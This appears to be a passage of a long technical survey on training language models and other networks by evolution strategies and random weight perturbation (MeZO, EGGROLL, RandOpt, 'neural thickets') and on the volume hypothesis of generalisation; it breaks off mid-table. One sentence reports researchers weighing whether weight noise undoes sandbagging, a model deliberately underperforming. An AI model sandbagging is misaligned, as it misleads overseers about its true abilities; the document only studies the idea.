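Another difference is that evolution changes a genome, which helps build a brain that then learns during its lifetime, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. In this respect, a genome is more like a network's design and training settings than its weights. The averaging argument therefore can't establish that a trained network will have a particular trait, even if evolved animals have it.

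### From simulated robots to language models

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues used ES to train deep networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The networks performed about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning with backpropagation, although Qiu and colleagues note that ES used data less efficiently. The main advantage of ES was that many machines could work in parallel and exchange only scores, since each could recreate the others' perturbations from their random seeds. Sarkar and colleagues give the largest population as 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues give it as 10,000. The networks had at most a few million parameters.

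*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) applied a similar method to simulated robots. The models had no hidden layers and at most a few thousand weights, but the method matched the data efficiency of the best methods of the time. Some of these tasks therefore required much smaller models than researchers had been using.

Malladi and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023). Their method, MeZO, measures the loss after adding a random perturbation to the parameters and again after subtracting it, which makes it a symmetric version of Nesterov's two-value method. It has no backward pass, so the computer doesn't have to store intermediate values. On one 80-gigabyte processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion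 for backpropagation.

On a model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, or 40,000 loss evaluations, which is far more steps than ordinary fine-tuning took. Wang, Chen and Tang note in *CurvZO* that such methods are typically slow or unstable because their gradient estimates are so noisy.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scoring 30 copies at each of 500 steps, or 15,000 in total. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that let the model generate answers and then use backpropagation to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models.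 For GRPO, it uses the better of two versions.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES came first on all seven models, with the same number of evaluated answers for each method. But backpropagation can't compute the gradient of a written answer's correctness, so all three methods relied on noisy estimates. PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient by choosing words at random, while ES changes the weights at random and then always picks the most likely word. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ES estimate is less noisy for long answers. The result doesn't show that ES would beat gradient descent on a loss whose gradient can be computed. The search for good PPO and GRPO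 settings was also small, with four combinations for each model.

The methods sometimes found different solutions. When the goal was shorter answers, models trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from the original model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained using ES, which had no such penalty, didn't do this in any of the reported runs.

Large populations are slow because every copy has its own full set of weights. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, reduces the work. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally needs a million random numbers per perturbation. EGGROLL draws one number for each row and one for each column, 2,000 in all, and changes each weight by the product of its row's and column's numbers. All copies can then share the multiplication by the unchanged matrix, and each needs only a small correction. For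 billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was competitive with one trained by GRPO.

### Progress when every copy is worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that ES doesn't depend on one of the copies happening to be better than the current model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, again with only 30 copies per step. Many copies beat the current model early on, and the model kept improving later, when almost none did.

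The seedling model can do the same. At w = 2.1, b = 1.0, the loss is 0.017, and the four perturbations from before give losses of 0.107, 0.067, 0.807 and 0.420, all higher because the copies overshoot the minimum. The differences between these losses still give the exact direction of the gradient, and a gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.005.

Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the current model, but training made less progress. When the weights change very slightly, the number of solved puzzles jumps erratically, which hides the small differences between good and bad directions. Larger perturbations make those differences easier to measure, but if the perturbations are too large, a copy's score no longer indicates whether a small step in the same direction would help.

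Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging. This improved the model, but less than averaging did. The result counts against a suggestion by Kucharavy and colleagues that averaging is unnecessary or even harmful because the helpful mutations are nearly at right angles to one another. Where the loss is close to linear, the gains from such mutations add up.

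### How the noise stays affordable

Dailey and colleagues split each ES step into a useful part along the gradient and a random part at right angles to it. If the score is locally linear, a copy's standardised score Z equals the component of its perturbation along the gradient. The average of that component times itself is 1, so the useful part has length α for any population size. In each of the other N − 1 directions, the average of P random products is typically about 1/√P. By Pythagoras' theorem, the random part has length

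α√((N − 1)/P)

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part of the step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part, so the step is at an angle of 89.996° to the gradient.

Repeated steps improve this ratio, because useful movements add up while random ones partly cancel. After 500 steps with α = 0.0005, the useful movement is at most 0.25 and the random movement is about 170. Dailey and colleagues cite measurements by Hoy and colleagues in which the total movement of fine-tuned models was within a few percent of the prediction for a random walk.

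Random movement does harm only in directions where the loss curves upwards. If ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the expected improvement from one step is roughly

α‖g‖ − (α²/2P) × (sum of the curvatures in all N directions)

when the scores give a clear signal. More copies make the second term smaller but don't increase the first. The improvement should therefore level off once the population is large enough, and in the Sudoku experiment it did so at about 30 copies.

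On a round bowl with curvature c in all N directions, the curvatures add up to Nc. With the best α, each scored copy then contributes 1/N of the gain from a gradient step, the usual factor of N. If only r directions have curvature c and the others are flat, the sum is rc and the factor is r, regardless of the number of parameters, as long as the population is much smaller than r.

### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

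Real curvatures are rarely all equal or zero, so Dailey and colleagues count the important ones with the effective rank:

effective rank = (sum of the curvatures)² / (sum of the squared curvatures)

If r directions have equal curvature and the rest are flat, the effective rank is r. For the earlier 100-dimensional bowl, with curvature 100 along half of its axes and 1 along the others, the effective rank is 51, and local random search took about 50 times as many steps as gradient descent. With only one steep axis, the effective rank is 3.9, and random search took less than three times as many steps as gradient descent. Malladi and colleagues had already proved that a similar effective rank can replace N in the theory of MeZO.

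Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning has this kind of landscape. They hypothesize that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. To test this, they made 240 randomly perturbed copies of each of four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored the copies on three reasoning tasks. The expected gain from the best copy levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for every size of model.

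The levelling off is weak evidence by itself because, as Liang and colleagues point out, the best score in any random sample levels off as the sample grows. If scores are normally distributed, going from 30 copies to 60 raises the expected best score by only 14%, measured from the average. Finding some improvement is also unsurprising, because about half of all sufficiently small random moves reduce any smooth loss with a nonzero slope. The gains remained measurable as the models grew more than tenfold, which is more informative. Even so, Liang and colleagues inferred the curvature from such behaviour rather than measuring it directly.

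Their hypothesis could also explain why, with fixed settings, the training score often rose, peaked and then fell, both with ES and with GRPO. In their model, the score improves quickly along the strongly curved directions, while random movement slowly builds up along the many weakly curved ones until it outweighs the gains. Stopping early or reducing the noise during training should then help.

The Sudoku results suggest that the number of important directions isn't tiny. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the average copy's score can fall below the current model's by at most √(r/2) times the spread of the scores, where r is the effective rank. Late in training, the gap was several times the spread. A gap of three times the spread would require an effective rank of at least 18, though the rank could still be far below 7 billion.

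Intrinsic dimension is a different measure of how many directions matter. To find it, researchers choose d random directions through the pretrained weights and train only along combinations of them. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives nearly the same performance as training all N parameters. In the seedling model with three parameters, where the growth rate is u + v, the perfect settings form a line. A random plane through the starting point almost always crosses that line, while a random line almost never does, so the intrinsic dimension is 2.

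In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that common pretrained models have very low intrinsic dimensions. In one case, training 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognising paraphrases. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the intrinsic dimension falls as models get larger. Gan and Isola report that Morris and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters. With so few parameters, even the full factor of N would be only 13.

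A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that ES will work. It means that moving the weights in a few directions is enough to reach a good setting, but ES moves them in all N directions at once. The effective rank therefore also has to be low enough that the random movement does little harm.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES ineffective and unstable for large language models, because nearly every perturbation is at right angles to the useful directions and the random movement accumulates. It proposes searching only within a small space built from known descent directions. The paper is right about the angles, but the successful runs show that ES can still make progress despite them.

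Stability depends on the population size. In experiments on school mathematics problems, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse later in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the results with 16, 32 and 64 copies differed much less. If the necessary population grew in proportion to N, the larger models should have needed more copies.

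### Starting from random weights

Most of this evidence comes from pretrained models, which can already do much of what the new task requires. Small random changes can also train some networks from scratch. Kucharavy and colleagues trained one this way, and Dailey and colleagues trained another, with 60,000 parameters, on MNIST using 16 copies per step. Again, the network improved even though nearly all the copies were worse. Qiu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Zhang, Clune and Stanley, who used ES on a network with about three million parameters. ES could approximate SGD's performance, but only with a large enough population.

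Language models are harder to train this way. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small one, with six layers of width 256, from scratch to predict text one character at a time. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of two, which MeZO uses, did much worse than large ones, and they conclude that methods like MeZO are unsuitable for pretraining.

With the largest population, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation and SGD. Bits per byte measures the average information needed to specify the next byte given the model's predictions, so lower is better. The ES run used about 180 times as many processor-hours. The two models also had different designs, and people usually train transformers with Adam because plain SGD trains them poorly. Both results are much worse than those of large language models,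 which achieve less than one bit per byte.

ES made it possible to train an unusual model whose weights were all 8-bit integers and whose only nonlinearity came from cutting off values outside the 8-bit range. ES could train it because it uses only the model's scores. Ordinary backpropagation can't do so directly, since it requires weights that change smoothly.

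## Random guessing around a pretrained model

Guess and check can draw its guesses from any distribution, and the choice strongly affects how often they fit. After three steps of gradient descent, the seedling model had w = 1.57, b = 1.06 and a loss of 0.26, still too high to count as a fit. Random guesses within 0.5 of those values fit about one time in four, compared with one in 260 for guesses from the original range. Guesses within 0.5 of the starting point, w = 0, b = 0, never fit.

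In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola did much the same with language models. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and found that many of the altered copies of a large model did a given task as well as the original or better.

### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the success rate of such guesses the solution density. Let θ be the trained weights, s(θ) the model's score on a task, and m a margin of improvement. Then

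δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

where ε adds an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If a model solves 60% of the problems in a test, δ(0.05) is the chance that a random copy solves at least 65%.

They measured this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using σ = 0.005. The tasks included Countdown, the number puzzle from the ES experiments, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. For the smallest model, 0% of 500 random copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share of copies that beat the original by a positive margin, such as 5%, also rose with model size.

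A figure near 50% is not very surprising, because about half of all tiny random changes help, and at a margin of zero, ties also count as successes. The smallest model's figures are more unusual, because this amount of noise made nearly every copy worse. Part of the rise may therefore mean only that larger models tolerate the same noise better. The rise at positive margins is stronger evidence, because tolerating the noise doesn't by itself produce a 5% gain.

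Gan and Isola also tested whether the same copies did well on every task. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between pairs of rankings from 1. The result would be 0 if all the rankings agreed and about 1 if they were unrelated. It rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists. But luck in the test scores would also make the rankings look unrelated, so this measure can't distinguish specialists from lucky copies.

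### Guess, select and vote

Their training method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add fresh random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small training set, usually 200 examples.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000, K = 50 and noise with σ between 0.001 and 0.003. Unlike ES, RandOpt has only one round of guessing, so all the copies can run at the same time. On 200 processors, a run with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes.

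Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and ES on six models and seven tasks, using the same amount of training computation for each method. They estimate that RandOpt can evaluate four times as many answers as GRPO and seven times as many as PPO with the same computation, mainly because it has no backward pass. RandOpt scored higher than all three in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K for the five instruction-tuned models.

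| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Llama 8B | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

RandOpt beats the three standard methods in every row, but it answers each question 50 times while they answer only once. In the last column, the model trained by ES also answers 50 times and returns its most common answer, and it beats RandOpt in every row. Across all 42 combinations, ES with this vote scored higher than RandOpt in 26, lower in 15 and the same in one. On Countdown, voting helped the other methods less. It raised OLMo 7B to about 79% with PPO, GRPO or ES, while RandOpt reached 85%.

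### How much the vote contributes

*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports average scores over five models and five tasks. The original models scored 41.9, the best of 5,000 randomly perturbed copies scored 43.5, and a vote among the best 50 copies scored 56.3. Voting therefore accounted for 12.8 of the 14.4 points gained. With one answer per question, PPO scored 47.7 and GRPO 48.8, both well above the best single copy.

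Estimates of the best copy's gain vary a lot. For Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K, it gained 9.1 points in Gan and Isola's experiments and 0.3 in Zhang and colleagues'. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 4.6 points with 1,000 copies.

A single copy chosen for its high score on 200 examples often does worse on new problems, because the score is partly luck. A model that gets two-thirds of all problems right has a sampling error of about 3.3 points on a test of that length. If 1,000 equally good models had independent errors, the best score among them would be about 11 points above that model's true accuracy. Copies of one model answering the same questions don't have independent errors, so the overestimate should be smaller, but it is still large.

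Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that the best copy of OLMo 7B on Countdown beat the original by 11 points on the examples used to select it and by 2.4 points on new ones. In a smaller test on new problems, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%, so selection added almost nothing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, ran a similar search with 300 copies of each of 18 models on GSM8K. In 12 models, at least one of the 20 best copies beat the original on new problems, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did.

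One way to test whether most of RandOpt's gain comes from voting is to have the unchanged model answer each question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and return the most common answer. Gan and Isola found this plain voting much weaker than RandOpt, with 66.8% against 85.0% for OLMo 7B on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues repeated the comparison using Gan and Isola's released code for RandOpt and got 92.0% for plain voting and 91.8% for RandOpt. For Qwen 3B on the same task, plain voting scored 12.8% in the original paper and 56.1% in the repeat, slightly above RandOpt's 53.5%. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over plain voting therefore came from a weak baseline.

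### Noise in the output instead of the weights

Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each of the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one. Each "copy" had its own list of random numbers, which stayed the same for every word it generated and every question, so one copy might always be slightly more likely to produce "therefore" and another less likely. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

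With 5,000 copies each, the two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, noise in the logits was better in three and worse in three. The table shows some of the results as percentages. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and the chemistry task is sorting reactions into ten types.

| Model and task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise in the logits | Plain voting |
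|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo 7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, chemistry | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

Selection matters more for weak models, where plain voting falls behind because correct answers are too rare to win. The large gain in the chemistry row may mean little, because a program that always names the most common type of reaction would score exactly 31.9%.

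These results undermine the idea that RandOpt works by finding expert networks near the pretrained one, since a fixed bias toward certain tokens performs as well as RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues explain the match with a linear approximation of how a small change to the weights shifts the logits. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which noise changed the model's most likely next token.

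The explanation fits RandOpt better than the measurements of solution density. The density measurements used σ = 0.005, and in Dufour and colleagues' test the approximation predicted only 47% of the changes at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Their largest language model had 7 billion parameters, while the highest densities came from a model with 32 billion. They say that useful structure may exist around pretrained weights, but that RandOpt's gains don't require it.

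Gan and Isola had already found that some of the improvement was superficial. They examined Qwen 3B's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, where a strict checker accepts an answer only in the required format. RandOpt got 86.7% of the questions right. That figure includes 19.0 percentage points from questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions where it had the wrong number. Correcting the format therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the new correct answers. For 0.7% of the questions, the original model had been right and RandOpt was wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture of corrected formats and corrected numbers.

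They considered whether the noise might be undoing sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability because of how it was trained. They think this is unlikely, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo, whose training data and methods are public.

Gröger and colleagues offer another explanation for why such crude changes can help. They trained models on a task by learning one list of numbers for each layer and adding it to that layer's hidden values, whatever the input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable numbers. Since the added lists are the same for every question, the model must still rely on its original weights to tell questions apart. A random change to the weights might help by happening to push the hidden values in a useful direction.

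To test this, they took nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, and measured how far they could rotate or rescale a trained push before it lost half its effect. They then ran the random search for the same behaviours. The search never succeeded in the quarter of cases that tolerated these changes least, and it succeeded in 17% of the quarter that tolerated them most. The correlation between tolerance and success was moderate (0.43), so tolerance is probably only part of the explanation.

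### Getting one good model out of many guesses

A vote among 50 copies takes 50 times as much compute per answer, and it doesn't work directly for stories or other open-ended text. Several follow-up studies therefore looked for a better single model or for ways to reduce the number of guesses needed.

*Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) kept the selection and the vote but adjusted the amount of noise for each part of the network. With Qwen 1.5B, 100 of these guesses did better than 300 ordinary ones on Countdown, and 25 did better than 300 on GSM8K. Good copies became only slightly more common, which would explain a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction in guesses on GSM8K rather than the 12-fold reduction observed. Most of the improvement came from copies whose correct answers combined better in the vote.

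After about 3,000 evaluations, the best single random copy scored 64.4% on GSM8K and 16.2% on Countdown, while ES scored 73.1% and 35.7%. For a single model, using the scores to move the centre of the search was therefore much more effective than picking the best random copy. A vote among 25 copies scored higher than ES on both tasks, with 74.4% on GSM8K and 39.1% on Countdown.

Cendra and colleagues used the results of earlier guesses to choose each new one, with a statistical model that predicts which changes will score well. They searched only combinations of 64 random directions. With 200 evaluations, the best copy matched or beat the best of 1,000 random guesses in most of their tests, though usually by a small margin. In one of ten runs with Qwen 3B on Countdown, the best copy reached 34.5%, against an average of 19.7%, but no later run found the same region of parameter space. On GSM8K,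 raising the score on the selection problems from about 80% to 88% did not improve results on new problems.

Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, presented at ICML 2026, points out that good copies can be common and still hard to identify. Lžičař tested whether a search restricted to a few learned directions could find them with the same number of evaluations as an unrestricted search. On four sets of Countdown problems with Qwen 7B, the restricted search did better on two and worse on two. Choosing copies by their test scores gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice.

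The best copies can also be merged. Zhang and colleagues combined their perturbations into a single change to the weights, giving more influence to those that scored well and agreed with the others. The merged models averaged 50.0, against 43.5 for the best single copy, using about 15% of RandOpt's training compute. With only one answer per question, they recovered more than half of the gain from voting.

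Gan and Isola used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of others. The best 50 copies wrote out solutions, and gradient descent trained the original model on those solutions. For Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K, the distilled model scored 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote. Their MIT post *Iterative RandOpt*, published in July 2026, repeats the process, starting each round of guessing from the model distilled in the previous round. After four rounds, OLMo 7B reached 92.9% on GSM8K as a single model, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. The guesses supply the training examples in this method, but gradient descent changes the weights, which moves the centre of the next search.

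### What pretraining changes

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much smaller network, which predicts the next value of a curve from the preceding ones. Feeding each prediction back in continues the curve. They gave the network the beginning of a straight line, made 1,000 noisy copies, and looked at how each copy continued it. The outcome depended on what the network had learned beforehand:

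- **No pretraining.** Small changes to the weights hardly affected the output. Larger ones did, but none of the copies continued the line well.
- **Pretraining on many kinds of curve**, including lines, sine waves and square waves. The copies produced many different continuations of the kinds seen in training, and some followed the line closely.
- **Pretraining on straight lines only.** The original network already continued the line almost perfectly, so guessing had nothing to improve.

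Randomly changing the weights of an untrained network produced another useless function, but in a network pretrained on varied data it often switched between behaviours the network had already learned. The network in the middle case had learned to draw lines but couldn't reliably identify a line from a short beginning. It is still unknown whether language models follow the same pattern, and Gan and Isola say they don't know exactly what in pretraining creates it.

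Even in this kind of small model, guessing is only sometimes the better method. In *When does RandOpt work?* (March 2026), Liu pretrained a similar network on sine waves and then adapted it to continue one particular curve. Adam's loss was about a thirtieth of RandOpt's on a curve of 20 points, but about three times RandOpt's on a curve of 100 points. On the longer curve, Adam had settled on predictions close to zero, which are never very wrong. Liu suspects that long chains of predictions make the loss too rugged for the gradient to be reliable. The results varied with the random seed, and Liu didn't tune either method systematically.

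The starting point mattered in the same way for language models. On Countdown, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size when it started from untrained weights. When it started from pretrained weights, it didn't help GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and gave Qwen 0.5B only a small gain, but accuracy rose quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters upward. In the abstract for ICML 2026, Gan and Isola attribute the failures to the rarity of good solutions around "smaller or insufficiently trained models".

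The gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. They also levelled off for the largest models, partly because those models were already good before any guessing. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require moving farther from the pretrained weights, where useful settings could again be too rare to find by guessing.

Whether random guessing gets harder as models grow therefore depends on where the guesses are centred. In these experiments, extra size made a useful guess more likely around pretrained weights but not around untrained ones. But gradient descent produced the pretrained weights, and each guess keeps nearly everything the model learned in pretraining. The 64% success rate around Qwen 32B is the chance that a guess does one task at least as well as a model that already exists. It doesn't measure the chance of finding such a model from scratch, which Scherlis and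 Belrose's estimate for the far smaller Pythia 31M suggests is negligible.

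## Whether random and gradient-trained networks generalise alike

With unlimited compute, guess and check would find one network that fits the training data and gradient descent would find another. Which network does better on new data depends on what kinds of function random settings compute and whether gradient descent favours some of the settings that fit the training data over others.

### Random networks favour simple functions

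A single neuron already shows a strong preference. Give it two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and let it answer "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are four possible inputs and so 16 possible ways to answer them. If all 16 were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. Drawing the three parameters from one normal distribution centred on zero gives very different figures:

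| What the neuron computes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
| Yes when the first input is 1 | 4.8% |
| Yes only when both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| Yes when exactly one input is 1 | 0% |

The constant answers are common because b appears in the sum for every input, so the four sums tend to have the same sign. No single neuron can compute the last function, the parity of the two inputs.

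In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the same kind of test on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one appeared in about 1% of samples. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

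To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and used the Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the string. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity. This is simplicity bias, and it agrees with a limit from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − aK(f))

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and c depend on the network but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity divides the limit by the same factor. The theory shows only that any bias should follow this pattern, so the counts are needed as evidence that networks are biased.

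Even with simplicity bias, a large share of random networks may compute complex functions. If the 1/r rule continues beyond the functions common enough to count, about half of all draws compute a function outside the 10^19 most common. Training data shift the balance towards simple functions, because nearly all the complex ones fail to match the data somewhere, while a simple function that matches the data keeps its whole share of the draws.

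Pakman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, which found that random networks in a "chaotic" regime had a weaker bias and generalised worse.

### The fit probability limits the error

A theorem links simplicity bias to generalisation through the fit probability p. Let n be the number of training examples and ε the average error, on new data, of the networks that guess and check returns. For a two-class task without label errors, Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

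−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

which holds for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets. For coin-toss labels, where p is 2^−n, the bound allows an error of about 50%, which is no better than chance. A higher fit probability gives a lower limit on the error, however many parameters the network has.

They applied this to 10,000 images from MNIST, divided into two classes. For a convolutional network, a standard design for images, the bound was 13.4% and the error after gradient training was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a fit probability of roughly 1 in 10^620, compared with 1 in 10^3,010 for labels guessed by coin toss. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than chance, and the error after gradient training was 32.0%.

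The theorem covers guess and check, while the measured errors come from gradient training. To connect them, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD picks almost evenly from all the parameter settings with zero training error. They also estimated p with a formula for infinitely wide networks. They tested the assumption on the seven-input network and found rough agreement, but they used Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD didn't reach zero training error on that task.

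### What the volume hypothesis claims

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) state the volume hypothesis precisely in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They define volume by drawing settings from a chosen distribution and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The volume of a group of settings is its share of the draws kept. The hypothesis is that settings that generalise well have a much larger volume than those that don't, or equivalently, that guess and check usually returns a network that generalises well.

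Gradient descent doesn't appear in this statement. To explain why trained networks generalise, one also has to claim that gradient descent picks fitting settings roughly according to volume. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish three versions of that claim:

- In the strong version, the chance that training ends at a setting depends only on its loss and on how likely the starting distribution was to produce it. They think this is probably false for real networks.
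- In the basin version, the rule holds between separate low-loss regions but not inside each one. A region twice as large attracts twice as many training runs, which may then gather in one part of it.
- In the restricted version, training may favour some regions beyond their volume, but differences in volume still matter more.

The restricted version compares two regions A and B that both fit the training data:

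ln(chance of ending in A / chance of ending in B) = ln(volume of A / volume of B) + ln(density ratio)

The density ratio is how much more often training ends in A than in B per unit of volume. If A generalises well and has 1,000 times the volume of B, and training favours B tenfold per unit of volume, training still ends in A 100 times as often as in B. The restricted version is the claim that the first term on the right is larger than the second.

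The seedling model with one measurement shows how the strong version can fail, because both procedures fit the measurement perfectly but the range of starting values affects their predictions differently. As before, guess and check with draws from −5 to 5 gives week-three predictions spread evenly between −1 and 13 centimetres. Gradient descent from random starts in the same range moves straight to the nearest fit, so its predictions run from −4 to 16 but cluster around 6. If it starts within 0.5 of zero, all its predictions lie between 5 and 7, close to the true 7.

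Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the task. Networks fitted to a hidden parity of many bits do no better than chance on new inputs, so the settings that generalise well can't have most of the volume for that task. Pakman and colleagues argue for this kind of reason that simplicity bias is the more basic idea. It depends only on the network and the sampling distribution, while how well a network generalises also depends on which new data it is tested on.

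### How often both procedures find the same function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct support for the strong version. It compares the functions found by SGD with those found by random sampling, one function at a time.

The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to separate odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run when it reached zero training error, and recorded the function each run found. For comparison, they drew a million functions that matched the training labels from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

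The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results for each method, and the two methods' probabilities of finding a given function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Adam and other variants of SGD gave similar results, as did tests on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

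Accuracy explains some of this agreement, but not all of it. Two accurate classifiers that tend to misclassify the same few images will often give the same 100 labels. However, Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network. Its error was 1.69%, yet the functions it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Random sampling therefore predicted SGD's results better than this theory of gradient descent did.

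The main weakness is that this evidence comes from a Gaussian process approximation, not from randomly guessed weights. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that it therefore doesn't apply to practical ones. Testing the claim on ordinary finite networks requires guessing and checking weights, which limits the training set to a few images.

### When gradient descent starts badly

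Chiang and colleagues found that, on small image tasks, networks produced by guess and check (drawing random weights until they fit the training data) generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD. They compared networks with similar training losses, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights, and concluded that any preference SGD itself has for networks that generalise well is a secondary effect.

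Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the similarity to the starting weights. They made 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. The table shows their average accuracy on the test images.

| Method and starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
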